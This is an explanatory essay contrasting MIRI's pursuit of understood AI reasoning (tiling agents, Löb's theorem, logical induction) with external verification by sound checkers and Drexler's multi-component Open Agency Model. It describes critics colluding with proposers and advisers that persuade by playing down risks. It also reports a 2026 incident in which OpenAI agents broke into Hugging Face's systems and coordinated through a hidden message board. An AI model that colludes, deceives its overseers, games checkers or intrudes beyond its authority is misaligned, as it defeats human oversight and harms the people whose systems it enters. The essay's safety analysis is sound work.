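# Understanding an AI's reasoning or checking it from outside: two grounds for trust in safe AI design

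## What it means to trust a system from inside or from outside

Designers of powerful artificial intelligence (AI) need some reason to believe that a system will not do serious harm, and two kinds of reason dominate the field. One is understood cognition, which means that the designers understand the system's reasoning well enough to say why it will behave as intended, even in situations nobody has tried. The other is external verification, in which an independent check passes or blocks the system's output without relying on how the system produced it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, pursued understood cognition. Many later proposals start from a system that nobody understands and rely on safeguards outside it. Computer scientists faced the same choice long before modern AI, even in programs as simple as those that sort lists.

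### Two ways to trust a sorting program

Bubblesort is a textbook method for sorting numbers. The program goes through the list from left to right, compares each number with the next, and swaps the two if the larger comes first. After one pass, the largest number is at the right-hand end. A second pass over the remaining numbers puts the next largest beside it, and so on until none remain.

Two observations prove that this always works. First, after every walk, the right-hand part of the list is in order, and every number in it is at least as large as every number still on the left, so when the left part is empty, the whole list is in order. Second, the program only swaps numbers, so it cannot drop or add any. This proof covers every possible list, and someone who relies on it trusts the program from inside.

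But proving that a method is correct does not prove that the code implementing it is correct. In 2015 TimSort, a more elaborate method, was the default in Java, Python and Android, and de Gouw and de Boer estimated that the number of devices using it was well into the billions. In *OpenJDK's Java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken*, de Gouw, Rot and colleagues (2015) tried to prove the Java version correct but failed because the code contained a bug that can crash the program. They wrote a corrected version and used a verification tool to prove it free of that bug.

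The alternative is to ignore the method and inspect each result. That takes a specification, a precise statement of what counts as a correct result. For sorting, the output must be in order and contain exactly the items of the input. Without the second requirement, a program that answers every request with "1, 2, 3" would pass. Real systems can also return well-ordered lists with items missing or added. In *SortBench*, Herbold (2025) asked seven language models to sort lists of up to 256 items, and scored order separately from faithfulness to the input. On the basic lists, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scored 0.998 out of 1 for order but only 0.912 for faithfulness.

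Checking that a sorting program's output is in order takes only one pass, but checking that two long lists have the same contents is about as hard as sorting, as Namjoshi and Zuck observe in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*. They therefore have the sorting program supply a certificate, which is evidence that comes with an output and is easier to check than to find. Here the certificate records where each item came from. Given 30, 10, 20, the program returns 10, 20, 30 together with the positions 2, 3, 1, because 10 was second in the input, 20 third and 30 first. The checker looks up each position, confirms that the item there matches, and marks the position as used. If a faulty program returns 10, 10, 20 with the positions 2, 2, 3, the checker finds position 2 already marked and rejects the answer. The checker's work grows only in proportion to the length of the list. Because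 the certificate refers to the specification rather than to a particular algorithm such as bubblesort, the same checker works for any sorting program that supplies one.

Replacing the proof with a check moves the locus of trust, the part of a design that must work as intended for its safety claim to hold, from the sorting program to the checker. The check works no matter how complicated the sorting program is. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) stress in *Certifying Algorithms* that a user can therefore accept answers from a program he or she could not understand. Checking can also take much less work. Namjoshi and Zuck compare two efforts on the same kind of step in a compiler, the software that turns human-written code into machine instructions. Proving a 1,000-line version of the step correct took roughly 10,000 lines of proof and more than a person-year. Making such a step produce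 certificates took 200 extra lines and three person-weeks.

Both routes rest on assumptions. A guarantee's trusted base is everything it assumes without proof. *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020), a computer-aided study of the smallest possible sorting circuits, defines the term as all the software, specifications and proofs that a person must check by hand to verify a result fully. McConnell and colleagues point out that, strictly speaking, proving bubblesort correct would also require verifying the processor, the operating system and the compiler. Checking the sorted output instead relies on the specification, the checker and the machine that runs the checker. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) uses a formal proof to show that the checker itself is correct. Such a proof is feasible because checkers are usually much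 simpler than the programs they check, and Namjoshi and Zuck's fourteen-line sorting checker has one. This shrinks the trusted base, but someone must still trust the proof tool and the specification.

### Why an unreliable program can give reliable answers

A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer. Formally, let x be the input, y the output and w the certificate, and let V(x, y, w) be true when the checker accepts. The checker is sound if y is a correct output for x whenever V(x, y, w) is true. It is complete if every correct output has at least one certificate that it accepts. A checker can be sound without being complete. For example, a checker that rejects everything is sound, but it is useless because it also rejects every correct output.

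A sound checker may reject correct work. If a program sorts a list correctly but garbles the positions in its certificate, the checker rejects the result because it has no valid evidence that the sort is correct. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, says this reduces efficiency but not assurance. Most importantly for AI, Tan also concludes that the guarantee does not depend on the reliability of the generator, the system that produces the answers. Suppose a generator gets one answer in a hundred right, and the checker accepts every right answer and no wrong one. The user waits through a hundred attempts on average, but every accepted answer is correct. A better generator would only reduce the average number of attempts.

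The wait may matter a great deal, however. A rejection leaves the user without an answer, so a design needs some fallback, and the checker's guarantee does not make the fallback safe. A checker on TimSort's output would have let no wrong list through, but the bug would still have crashed the program. The guarantee that a wrong answer never gets through also depends on the checker having no flaws. If it has one, the risk depends again on what kind of system generates the answers. A sloppy program may run for years without hitting the flaw, while a system trained to get its answers accepted may well find it.

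### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Checking that a list is sorted is mainly simpler than sorting it, since sorting is already fast. For some other problems, checking a solution is also much faster than finding one. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives jigsaw puzzles and Sudoku as everyday examples. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the larger example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. No known method is significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But given 300 names, a computer has to look up only 44,850 pairs. The P versus NP problem is whether everything that is quick to check is also quick to find. It remains open, and Fortnow believes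 the answer is no.

In July 2026, for example, work by the AI system Claude Fable led to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture held that a polynomial map must have an inverse if it passes a certain test (its Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant). The counterexample consists of three polynomials in three variables that pass the test but send three different points to the same place, so no inverse can exist. Anyone who can do arithmetic with fractions can confirm by hand that the three points land in the same place. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao called the verification extremely quick but thought a brute-force search highly unlikely to find the example, since more than a thousand coefficients have to cancel. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian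 Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) dated their own computer-checked confirmation to the day of the announcement.

Some answers are harder to check. A list of 300 names proves that a circle of friends exists, but nobody knows a comparably short proof, for networks in general, that no such circle exists. Similarly, in the sorting-circuit study, a single circuit was enough to prove that its size is sufficient, but ruling out every smaller circuit took a long formal derivation. Tan notes that an AI generator adds nothing useful when checking its answer means repeating the original work.

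### Why training does not reveal how a network reasons

A checker treats the generator as a black box, a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose internal reasoning they do not understand. Treating bubblesort this way is a choice, but modern AI models are normally black boxes because of how developers make them.

A neural network is a very long calculation. Numbers that represent the input, such as the words of a question, pass through many layers of simple arithmetic and come out as numbers that represent an answer. The result depends on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has billions of them, and they start out random. During training, a computer runs the network on a batch of examples and measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. It then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have reduced the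 error, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. It repeats this with many more batches. A language model first learns in this way to predict the next piece of a text. Later training adjusts it towards answers that people or automatic tests rate highly.

The developers choose the layout of the network, the examples and the measure of error, but they do not choose the weights. A bubblesort program contains a step that somebody had in mind, "swap if the larger comes first", but nothing in the finished network corresponds to a step of that kind. When the measure of error depends only on outputs, two networks that reach the same answers by different procedures get the same score, so the developers cannot learn from the score which procedure they have. They can print out every weight, but a printout of billions of numbers does not explain how the network reaches its answers. Fortnow wrote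 in Computational Complexity in December 2026 that we have "no real idea" why neural networks have the power they do. Interpretability researchers try to reconstruct the reasoning afterwards from the network's internal computations.

When OpenAI's o3-mini had to put lists of number words in alphabetical order, it often converted the words into numerals and sorted those instead. No programmer had written that step, and Herbold discovered it by looking through the outputs.

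### Three strengths of claim

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes intrinsic trust, which is based on a system's observable reasoning, from extrinsic trust, which is based on its behaviour. Only extrinsic trust is possible for a black box. But evidence from outside can support claims of very different strength, and people arguing about AI safety often shift from one claim to another.

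A tester who runs a sorting program on 500 lists and sees no mistake knows that it sorted those lists correctly, but strictly speaking, this doesn't prove that it will sort the next one. TimSort still had a bug after far more use than any test could give it.

A bounded failure rate on a stated distribution is a stronger claim. The tester defines a population of cases and draws from it at random. If the program fails on a fraction f of that population, the chance of k clean results in a row is (1 − f)^k. For f = 1% and k = 299, this is just under 5%, so after 299 clean results the tester can say with 95% confidence that the program fails at most 1% of the time. Tan calculates that lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 2,995 clean cases. The requirement grows roughly as 3/f, so a bound of one in a million takes about three million cases. The claim applies only to that population and that version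 of the system, so it lapses if the developers retrain the model or an opponent starts choosing the inputs. Even while it holds, it doesn't guarantee that any single answer is correct.

The strongest claim that outside checking can support has no failure rate. If a sound checker accepts an output, that output meets the specification, whatever the input. This requires no sampling and holds even if the generator is malicious. A full proof of the program is equally general and also establishes that every run will succeed, whereas a checker gives a guarantee only for the runs it accepts.

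Even so, a sound checker guarantees only that a result meets the formal specification. Tan treats whether that specification captures what people wanted as a separate question. In Herbold's example of number words, sorting "one, two, three" alphabetically gives "one, three, two". A sound checker for alphabetical order would accept that result even if the user wanted numerical order. With sorting, the user can notice the problem and rewrite the specification. But a requirement such as "do no serious harm" has no agreed formal statement to rewrite, and Namjoshi and Zuck list certifying machine-learning models with imprecise or incomplete specifications as an open problem.

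Anyone who offers a design for safe AI, on either ground, should therefore answer three questions. What must work as intended, and what does the guarantee assume without proof? If all of that holds, is the result a clean test record, a bounded failure rate, or a statement about every possible output? What does the guarantee not cover, either because the specification omits it or because the system can affect the world by a route that isn't checked?

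## MIRI's agent whose reasoning is understood before it runs

According to MIRI's later account, its main research from 2013 sought to understand a powerful AI's reasoning before anyone switched the system on. Its researchers wanted the same assurance about anything the system might later build or become. A theorem of mathematical logic was an obstacle to this second aim, and researchers were still working on ways around it in 2025.

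### Why MIRI wanted more than tests

In 2002 Bird and Layzell described a search program meant to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this design in a simulation that contained only the features its designers thought relevant. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) took the case as a warning in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's first research agenda. They argued that a system smarter than its designers would find many more solutions its designers had not imagined, and that a single surprise could be catastrophic. They did not consider extensive testing enough, even together with a feeling that the system would go on working.

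MIRI's researchers asked that designers have a precise, formal understanding of what problem the system is meant to solve and why this particular system should solve it. Explaining why had to wait until practical designs existed, but work on specifying the problem could begin at once.

Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that follows the tree of all possible moves and replies and works backwards from the endings. No computer can build the whole tree, but a designer who understands it knows what a practical program's shortcuts are approximating, and would otherwise have little reason to trust them. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the equivalent of Shannon's tree for intelligence in general.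 Their open problems included how an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent itself, what makes one action better than another, and how to make an agent accept correction. They considered program verification crucial but left it out because many people were already working on it.

MIRI (2017) later used the term "strong white-boxed system understanding" for what the developers of a powerful system would need to know. They should know what problem each part of the system is working on and how the parts interact, and be able to account for all of its advanced computation, much as a security expert can explain why a well-designed program has no unforeseen weaknesses. They should also write down and check every assumption behind that account, and change the system only in ways that keep the account possible. Ordinary training fails this last condition because nobody can say what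 each part of the resulting network does.

MIRI meant this requirement for one project, not for every AI product. The project would use AI for a small set of engineering tasks, enough to end the period in which somebody might build a catastrophic AI. MIRI calls this a pivotal act. The system would have only the capabilities the tasks required, but these would still be great enough to make a mistake disastrous.

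### Approving a successor nobody can predict

People may build a less capable system that improves itself or designs its own replacement, and never design a superintelligent one directly. The outcome would then depend on how well the first system reasons about its successors. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the difficulty by comparing a military drone with an artificial general. Existing verification methods could ensure that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but a general in charge of a whole war is much harder to verify because it must be free to come up with strategies that nobody listed in advance.

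An agent that designs a smarter successor therefore has to approve the way the successor chooses actions without knowing which actions it will choose. If the agent could work out what the successor would do in every situation, it would already be as smart as the successor, just as anyone who could predict every move of a chess grandmaster could play as well as the grandmaster. This is Vinge's principle, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict smarter-than-human agents.

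Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that would approve building very similar agents with the same goals, which would approve others in turn. They called this tiling because the design repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, give a more general definition: a set of an agent's properties tiles if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. A safety rule that an AI would remove at the first opportunity therefore does not tile, even if it works well at first.

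To make the problem exact, MIRI's researchers modelled agents that act only on formal proofs. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares doubted that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on proofs. They chose this model because proof was the best available model of reasoning about a successor in general terms, while the usual model of a rational agent, which calculates the expected value of each action, does not respect Vinge's principle. Another reason was that people use formal logic when they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software.

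Suppose, then, that an agent has a goal G, for example that no catastrophe happens. It reasons in a formal theory T, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof. Its rule for acting is:

*Do action b only if T proves "if I do b, then G".*

This resembles the sorting checker, which accepts an answer only with a valid certificate. The agent can apply the same rule to successors, building one only with a proof that it is safe. Many people suggest this as the solution to safe self-modification. MIRI's problem arises here because the agent must approve another agent like itself, which the sorting checker never had to do.

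### The Löbian obstacle

Write □P for "T proves P". Any theory that can express a reasonable amount of arithmetic can also express statements like this about its own proofs. It seems harmless for such a theory to include the principle □P → P, meaning "if T proves P, then P is true". Löb's theorem shows that it is far from harmless:

*If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.*

The proof uses a sentence L that T can prove equivalent to □L → P. Gödel's methods for making a sentence refer to itself guarantee that L exists. Suppose that T proves □P → P. T can then prove each of the following steps.

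1. If T proves L, then T also proves □L → P, because the two are equivalent.
2. If T proves L, then T can check that proof, so T also proves □L.
3. Together these give a proof of P. So □L → □P.
4. By supposition □P → P, and therefore □L → P.
5. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L. It follows that T proves □L, and by step 4 it proves P.

If P is a falsehood such as "0 = 1", □P → P means that T is consistent. The theorem then implies that a theory that proves its own consistency also proves that 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

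Suppose the agent is considering a successor that uses the same theory, T, and the same rule. The agent cannot list the successor's future actions, but it knows that the successor will take an action b only if T proves "if b, then G". To conclude that G will hold, the agent must be able to infer that "if b, then G" is true from the fact that T proves it, for every action b the successor might take. In symbols, it needs □(b → G) → (b → G).

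By Löb's theorem, T can prove this for a particular b only if T already proves that b is safe. Suppose one possible action is to release a deadly virus. If T proved that any conclusion the successor reached about that action would be correct, T would also prove that releasing the virus causes no catastrophe, and the agent's own rule would allow the agent to release it. The agent could instead prove separately that each possible action is safe, but that would mean listing the successor's actions in advance, which Vinge's principle rules out.

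The successor may have no flaw. Everything T proves may be true, and a mathematician who trusts T has good reason to approve both agents. The problem arises because the agent has to reach this verdict using only T.

Giving each successor a weaker theory avoids the problem, but only for a limited number of generations. Let T₀ be the weaker theory, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom "if T₀ proves P, then P" for every sentence P. An agent that reasons in T₁ can approve a successor that reasons in T₀, but that successor cannot approve a copy of itself. To allow more generations, the designers could construct T₂ from T₁ in the same way, then T₃ from T₂, and so on. An agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can then have a hundred generations of successors, but the last still cannot approve a copy of itself. Each successor can also prove less than the one before, although self-improvement was supposed to make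 successors more capable.

### Ways past the theorem

An endless stack of theories, each proving the next trustworthy, would never run out, but theories arranged this way cannot all be true of the ordinary counting numbers. The procrastination paradox shows why. An agent wants a button to be pressed at some point, and it can press the button now or leave the job to its successor. The successor will act only on a proof that the button gets pressed, and the agent trusts the successor's proofs, so it can prove that waiting is safe. The successor reasons the same way about the next agent, and nobody ever presses the button. Any repair therefore has to give agents less than complete trust in their successors.

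One partial repair, parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same theory but slightly weakens what each may conclude from the others' proofs. It adds to the theory a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, and an axiom that if the theory proves a statement about κ, and κ is greater than 0, then the statement is true of κ − 1. Löb's theorem does not apply because the agent accepts the statement for κ − 1, while the theory proved it for κ.

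The agent's goal becomes "no catastrophe in the next κ steps". A successor that takes over after one step acts only if it has proved that its own next κ steps will be safe. From this, the first agent can conclude that κ − 1 of those steps will be safe. It checks the first step itself, which brings the total to κ, so it can approve the successor. An agent with the button can no longer put off pressing it, because κ might be 0, which would leave no later step in which to press it. The method is better suited to goals that divide into steps, such as avoiding disaster at every moment, than to a goal with no deadline.

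Another route is to use probabilities, since real agents are rarely certain. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. But Soares and Fallenstein reported in 2014 that many of the obstacles carried over to early attempts to combine logic with probability.

Those attempts also faced a more basic problem. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows all the logical consequences of what it believes. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a Rube Goldberg machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. According to the theory, someone who knew exactly how the machine was built would also know which chute the ball comes out of, but in practice that person might not have had time to work it out. Similarly, an agent that reasons about a smarter program may have the complete code and still not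 know what the program will do.

In 2016 Garrabrant and four colleagues published a theory of this kind of uncertainty and called the theory logical induction. Traditionally, a set of beliefs counts as rational if no bookmaker can offer bets that the believer would accept and be certain to lose money on. This test is too strict for someone who is still working through the mathematics, since a bookmaker who has worked out more can always win. Logical induction requires only that no reasonably simple and fast betting strategy can win unlimited money from the reasoner. A reasoner that meets this standard can give sensible odds on a far-off digit of π before calculating it. Its beliefs about its own beliefs are also reliable, which is necessary for reasoning about successors.

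However, the theory does not tell an agent how to act. Demski and colleagues point out that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has not yet had time to correct them. This creates a difficulty for the decision rule they prefer, updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

They prefer the rule because more familiar ones do not tile. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth $45 on average (half of $100 minus half of $10). But once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that follows one of the standard decision theories refuses. Before the toss, such an agent would therefore want to rewrite itself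 into one that pays. An updateless agent already pays, so it has no reason to change.

Demski and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an updateless agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself, though they call their results mathematical sketches. The most informative version of the theorem respects Vinge's principle, since the agent knows that the same rule will choose its later actions but not what those actions will be. The assumptions are strong. Each self-modification may change the agent's response to only one observation, and may not force further self-modifications. The agent must also estimate the value of its future best choice as accurately as if it already knew that choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up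 to their paper, relaxes the chess-move assumption by letting the agent's estimate fall short, provided that the average shortfall shrinks to zero as the agent learns.

In 2018 Soares wrote that he had stumbled on a solution to the original tiling problem and promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually". Demski and colleagues cite no tiling paper by Soares in their 2025 account.

Even a complete solution would rest on several assumptions. The theory T must be true, the hardware must run the program faithfully, and the agent's beliefs about what its actions cause must be accurate. Above all, the goal G must describe what people want, because tiling preserves whatever goal the agent starts with, including a harmful one.

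### A replacement for training, and its failure

The theory of tiling doesn't explain how to build a capable AI. By 2018 the field was doing this by training neural networks with gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to a network's weights. That year MIRI announced that it was looking for alternative foundations for optimization, "designed for transparency and alignability from the get-go". It wanted them to be as widely applicable as gradient descent, but not necessarily as fast or as easy to use. Soares warned that the new methods would not be able to tell pictures of cats from other pictures any time soon.

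MIRI said it took this approach because making existing systems more robust would not solve the problem. Even after major progress on robustness, an advanced AI built on similar principles would be "too opaque to align in practice". Soares supported this with an analogy to evolution, which selected human ancestors only for passing on their genes. The resulting brains pursue other things that used to go along with that, which is why people enjoy ice cream and use birth control. Training similarly selects a network by its score, so it may produce a system that pursues something merely correlated with the score, and the score would not show this.

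The analogy to evolution shows how training could go wrong, but not how often it does. Unlike evolution, developers can inspect the AI during training and change the procedure partway through. Whether they can understand the AI well enough by inspecting it is a separate dispute, and Yudkowsky is among those who have doubted it.

MIRI also decided to keep most of its new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares thought that a real understanding of optimization might help people build more powerful AI as well as safer AI, and reported that researchers thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private. He expected secrecy to reduce feedback and make recruitment and fundraising harder. When the work ended, secrecy also left outsiders with almost nothing from which to judge what had gone wrong.

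The project ended within about two years. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He did not know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. They stopped partly because the work was going too slowly for the time they thought was left before somebody built an AI with general human abilities. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved on to new experiments.

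The verdict covered the directions that MIRI had begun in 2017. MIRI had other projects, but none of them replaced the abandoned plan. It continued its older theoretical research and called two new mathematical frameworks its most interesting public work of 2020. It also tried something closer to mainstream AI with the Visible Thoughts Project, which aimed to collect stories annotated with the reasoning behind them.

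By 2024 MIRI had changed its priorities. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) put public communication and policy change first. MIRI had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem in time, and relatively more hopeful about an agreement between governments to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. That summer abramdemski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, reported that MIRI had closed its Agent Foundations team and that he had lost his job. Several former members looked for a new institutional home, but a commenter on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter reported that their network had received relatively little funding. In its appeal for donations the following year, MIRI (2025) described its recent work as raising the alarm about the race to superintelligent AI.

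### Was the theory ever meant to reach a real system?

Critics had doubted the programme well before 2020, often because they could not see how its results would make any actual AI safer. This was hard to see partly because its supporters had different results in mind. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) distinguishes four arguments for the research. The most modest is that it helps people understand some safety problems, whether or not other research would help more. For instance, the computer scientist Wei Dai valued decision theory for helping to explain how an AI with a flawed decision procedure might fail.

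MIRI's own staff most often justified the work as "deconfusion", which Soares described as becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity. At ten he was puzzled that eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were no clearer about it. Later mathematicians worked out the concepts, and by twenty he had learned them without having to be a genius. Soares thought that "optimization" and "aiming" an AI at a task were still as poorly understood as infinity was in 1700. Yudkowsky compared the situation to planning a Moon landing before anyone had discovered calculus or Newton's laws.

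The two remaining cases require an exact theory. In one, the theory is good enough for people to build a safe agent from the ground up. In the other, people can use it to roughly predict the behaviour of any agent, including one that somebody else trained as a black box. Rice and Manheim express the difference using P(x), which means that people can understand and predict how the AI system x will act. Building a safe agent requires P(x) to be true for at least one x, whereas predicting any agent requires it to be true for every x.

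The difference determines whether the theory could help with the systems companies build. A theory of one understandable agent makes the world safer only if developers choose to build that agent, and they have chosen trained networks instead. A theory that covered every agent would apply to those networks too, but it would be much harder to find. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for such a theory, although the independent researcher John Wentworth had.

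Daniel Dewey, then a programme officer at the funder Open Philanthropy, made the best-known version of the objection in 2017. He pointed to AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that learns to act well in any environment a computer could simulate. AIXI is very close in spirit to MIRI's research, but it did not seem to have been applicable to real AI systems. Dewey thought that MIRI's theories might also prove too demanding to use in practice. Two other safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, doubted that an exact theory exists. Christiano saw reasons to expect the details of good reasoning to be messy. Shah expected MIRI's theories to remain too imprecise to support the further layers of theory and engineering needed to build a working system.

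Soares replied that the critics had mistaken the purpose of logical induction. Practical researchers were not using it, but it was not meant for them. A few years earlier, nobody could write down a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, and he was pleased that this had changed. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, conceded that most of MIRI's efforts would have seemed "inane" to her without the concept of deconfusion.

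This reply answers the complaint that nobody runs a logical inductor. The Löbian obstacle is a good example of what deconfusion can achieve, since it shows exactly why "require a proof of every change" fails for an agent that has to approve agents like itself. But the reply also concedes a lot, because clearer concepts do not by themselves guarantee anything about a particular AI. Somebody still has to turn them into a design, and developers have to adopt it. Progress is also hard to measure, and Soares admitted that outsiders would have to judge it mostly by abstract arguments, with few demonstrations. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee, speaking personally, defended the Agent Foundations team by saying that its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. That would show influence on how people think about AI, but it doesn't answer Dewey's objection, which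 was about how they build it.

The record counts heavily against MIRI's plan as a way to make AI safe on the timescale MIRI expected. It is much weaker evidence about whether powerful AI can be safe without understood cognition. Understanding could still be necessary if Soares and his colleagues failed because they carried out the project badly, because the subject is very hard, or because their particular theory was flawed. In its 2020 update, MIRI said its leaders remained pessimistic about most other proposals, and its later strategy fits that view. People who believe that understanding is necessary, and that nobody will achieve it in time, have good reason to ask governments to stop the development of powerful AI.

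But MIRI had not proved that understanding is necessary. The 2014 agenda mainly contrasts formal understanding with testing backed by intuition, and leaves out the guarantee that a sound checker can give. Soares and Fallenstein did consider keeping a dangerous system within limits, but thought that restricting a superintelligent agent's actions might be quite difficult. They again used the oscillator as an example, since a capable search may use whatever is physically within reach. They preferred an agent with no incentive to deceive or escape to one that tries and fails.

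Their argument is strongest for an AI that acts freely in the world, where nobody can list every harmful action or monitor every way to cause it. It is weaker for an AI that only answers questions whose answers a machine can check. Yudkowsky has objected that such an AI, for example one that produces only machine-checked proofs, could not do enough to stop others from building a dangerous AI. Whether he is right depends on which tasks would be enough and how many of them have results a machine can check.

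## Learned components with narrow tasks and readable reasoning

While MIRI looked for a replacement for ordinary training, other researchers kept trained networks and tried to make part of their reasoning understandable. Some propose dividing a large job among many systems, so that people can read what the systems send each other even if they cannot understand how each one works inside. Others want a system to write out its reasoning in words, as the most capable language models already do.

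### One factory, many systems

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could have superintelligent help with any task without building a single agent that pursues goals of its own. Developers would keep making specialised systems, including some that help to develop other systems, and divide the work among them. He called the result Comprehensive AI Services. In 2023 he adapted the idea to large language models as the Open Agency Model, in which some models propose plans, others criticise those plans, and others carry out limited steps.

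Building a factory is one of his examples of a suitable task. People start by saying what they want the factory to make. One system turns their words and sketches into a rough concept, and another turns the concept into technical requirements, which the people check and correct. Several models then propose designs. Simulations score each design against the requirements, and most are rejected. Other models look for faults in the rest, such as costs that the proposer left out or side effects that people would object to. The people in charge choose from a short list that gives the expected costs, benefits and risks of each design. Separate systems, each with a budget and a deadline, start ordering materials and scheduling the work only after that choice. Others compare the results with the plan, which people can revise between stages.

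Every model in this chain may be a black box, and Drexler thought it unwise to expect anything else. The plan has to be readable, because the systems that carry it out need to read it. He added, "with caveats", that people may be able to read it too, and that they can reject a plan that comes with a poor explanation. Software can also check a plan once it exists outside the models, as davidad proposed in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*.

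Designers can also limit a black box by controlling what goes into it. A component cannot pass on information it never had, however it encodes its messages. Drexler's example is that nobody could get a Wikipedia article out of a system that has learned physics but has never been exposed to language. People can monitor which other services a component calls on, too. A system that organises food production will naturally request help with cooking and delivery, but a request for help making nerve poisons should set off an alarm.

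A narrow task can require broad knowledge. Translating well may require knowledge of sport, chemistry and human motives, but a translation program only turns one text into another. No one had to write a formal specification of translation, because the examples and the scoring method define the task well enough for training. Doing without a formal specification makes Drexler's approach much easier to apply than a sound checker, but it also means that no part of the system can prove a plan safe.

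The people who choose between designs depend on the advice they get, so Drexler considers how to train the adviser. Suppose that a design is worth V if people build it and nothing if they don't. An adviser trained to bring about good results maximises

*P(accept) × E(V | accept)*,

which is the chance that people take the advice multiplied by its average value if they do. Such an adviser scores better by being more persuasive, for example by playing down a risk. Drexler would train it on E(V | accept) alone, so that persuasion earns nothing.

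### Do narrow parts make a safe whole?

Drexler warned in 2019 that stable components can together produce harmful behaviour that nobody expected, and that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents. Services that can build any kind of AI can also build a dangerous one, and he thought somebody would probably build general agents unless others actively prevented it. The safeguards he describes "mitigate but do not solve" the problem of controlling such agents.

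Even a single part may be dangerous. To plan a factory well, a model has to understand engineering, suppliers and the people who will approve the plan. A model that understands all this is again a powerful system whose aims the designers do not know, and it could hide something harmful in a plan that looks sound. But if no part understands that much, the whole system may be too weak for the most important jobs.

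Drexler's Open Agency Model separates roles, and he says that arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of them, so he does not rely on keeping the parts weak. Much of the safety comes from the critics. Suppose each of five critics catches a certain kind of bad plan four times out of five. If their failures are independent, all five miss it with probability 0.2⁵, or about once in 3,000 times. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, they may all miss it one time in five. If they collude with the proposer, they may let it through every time.

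Drexler argues that collusion is fragile. It is easiest among a few similar systems that deal with each other repeatedly, can see each other's actions and know that the others are in the same position. Designers can reverse these conditions. They can use many systems with different training and information, give some of them opposing objectives, and start each job with a copy that has no memory of earlier jobs. The collusion then fails if even one critic reports the flaw it was meant to hide. Some people worry that superintelligent systems would infer that others like them exist and would cooperate even in near isolation. Drexler replies that they would also infer that systems unlike them exist, and would recognise that collusion is risky.

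Drexler explains how designers might prevent collusion, but they still have to apply his methods. A company that used one large model for every role, as the 2023 version allows, would lose much of the diversity that the 2019 argument relies on. In 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026) describes the agents as a kind of swarm, and TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra* mentions a hidden message board through which they influenced one another. The incident does not refute Drexler, because nobody had set these agents up as independent critics with opposing objectives, but it shows that agents with a shared channel can start working together when nobody intended it.

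Competition could also reduce human involvement, since a company that waits for human approval at every stage may be slower than one that lets AI decide. Drexler replies that speed matters most in tactical decisions, such as missile defence and financial trading, where he expects AI to take control. He thinks quality matters more in strategy, and that an AI that can make an excellent decision can also offer people several excellent options. People can also set the goals of automated AI research and monitor it from outside without slowing down each experiment. He is less hopeful about AI advice, because developers who compete for customers have a reason to make it appealing even when it is harmful, regardless of which training rule would be safest.

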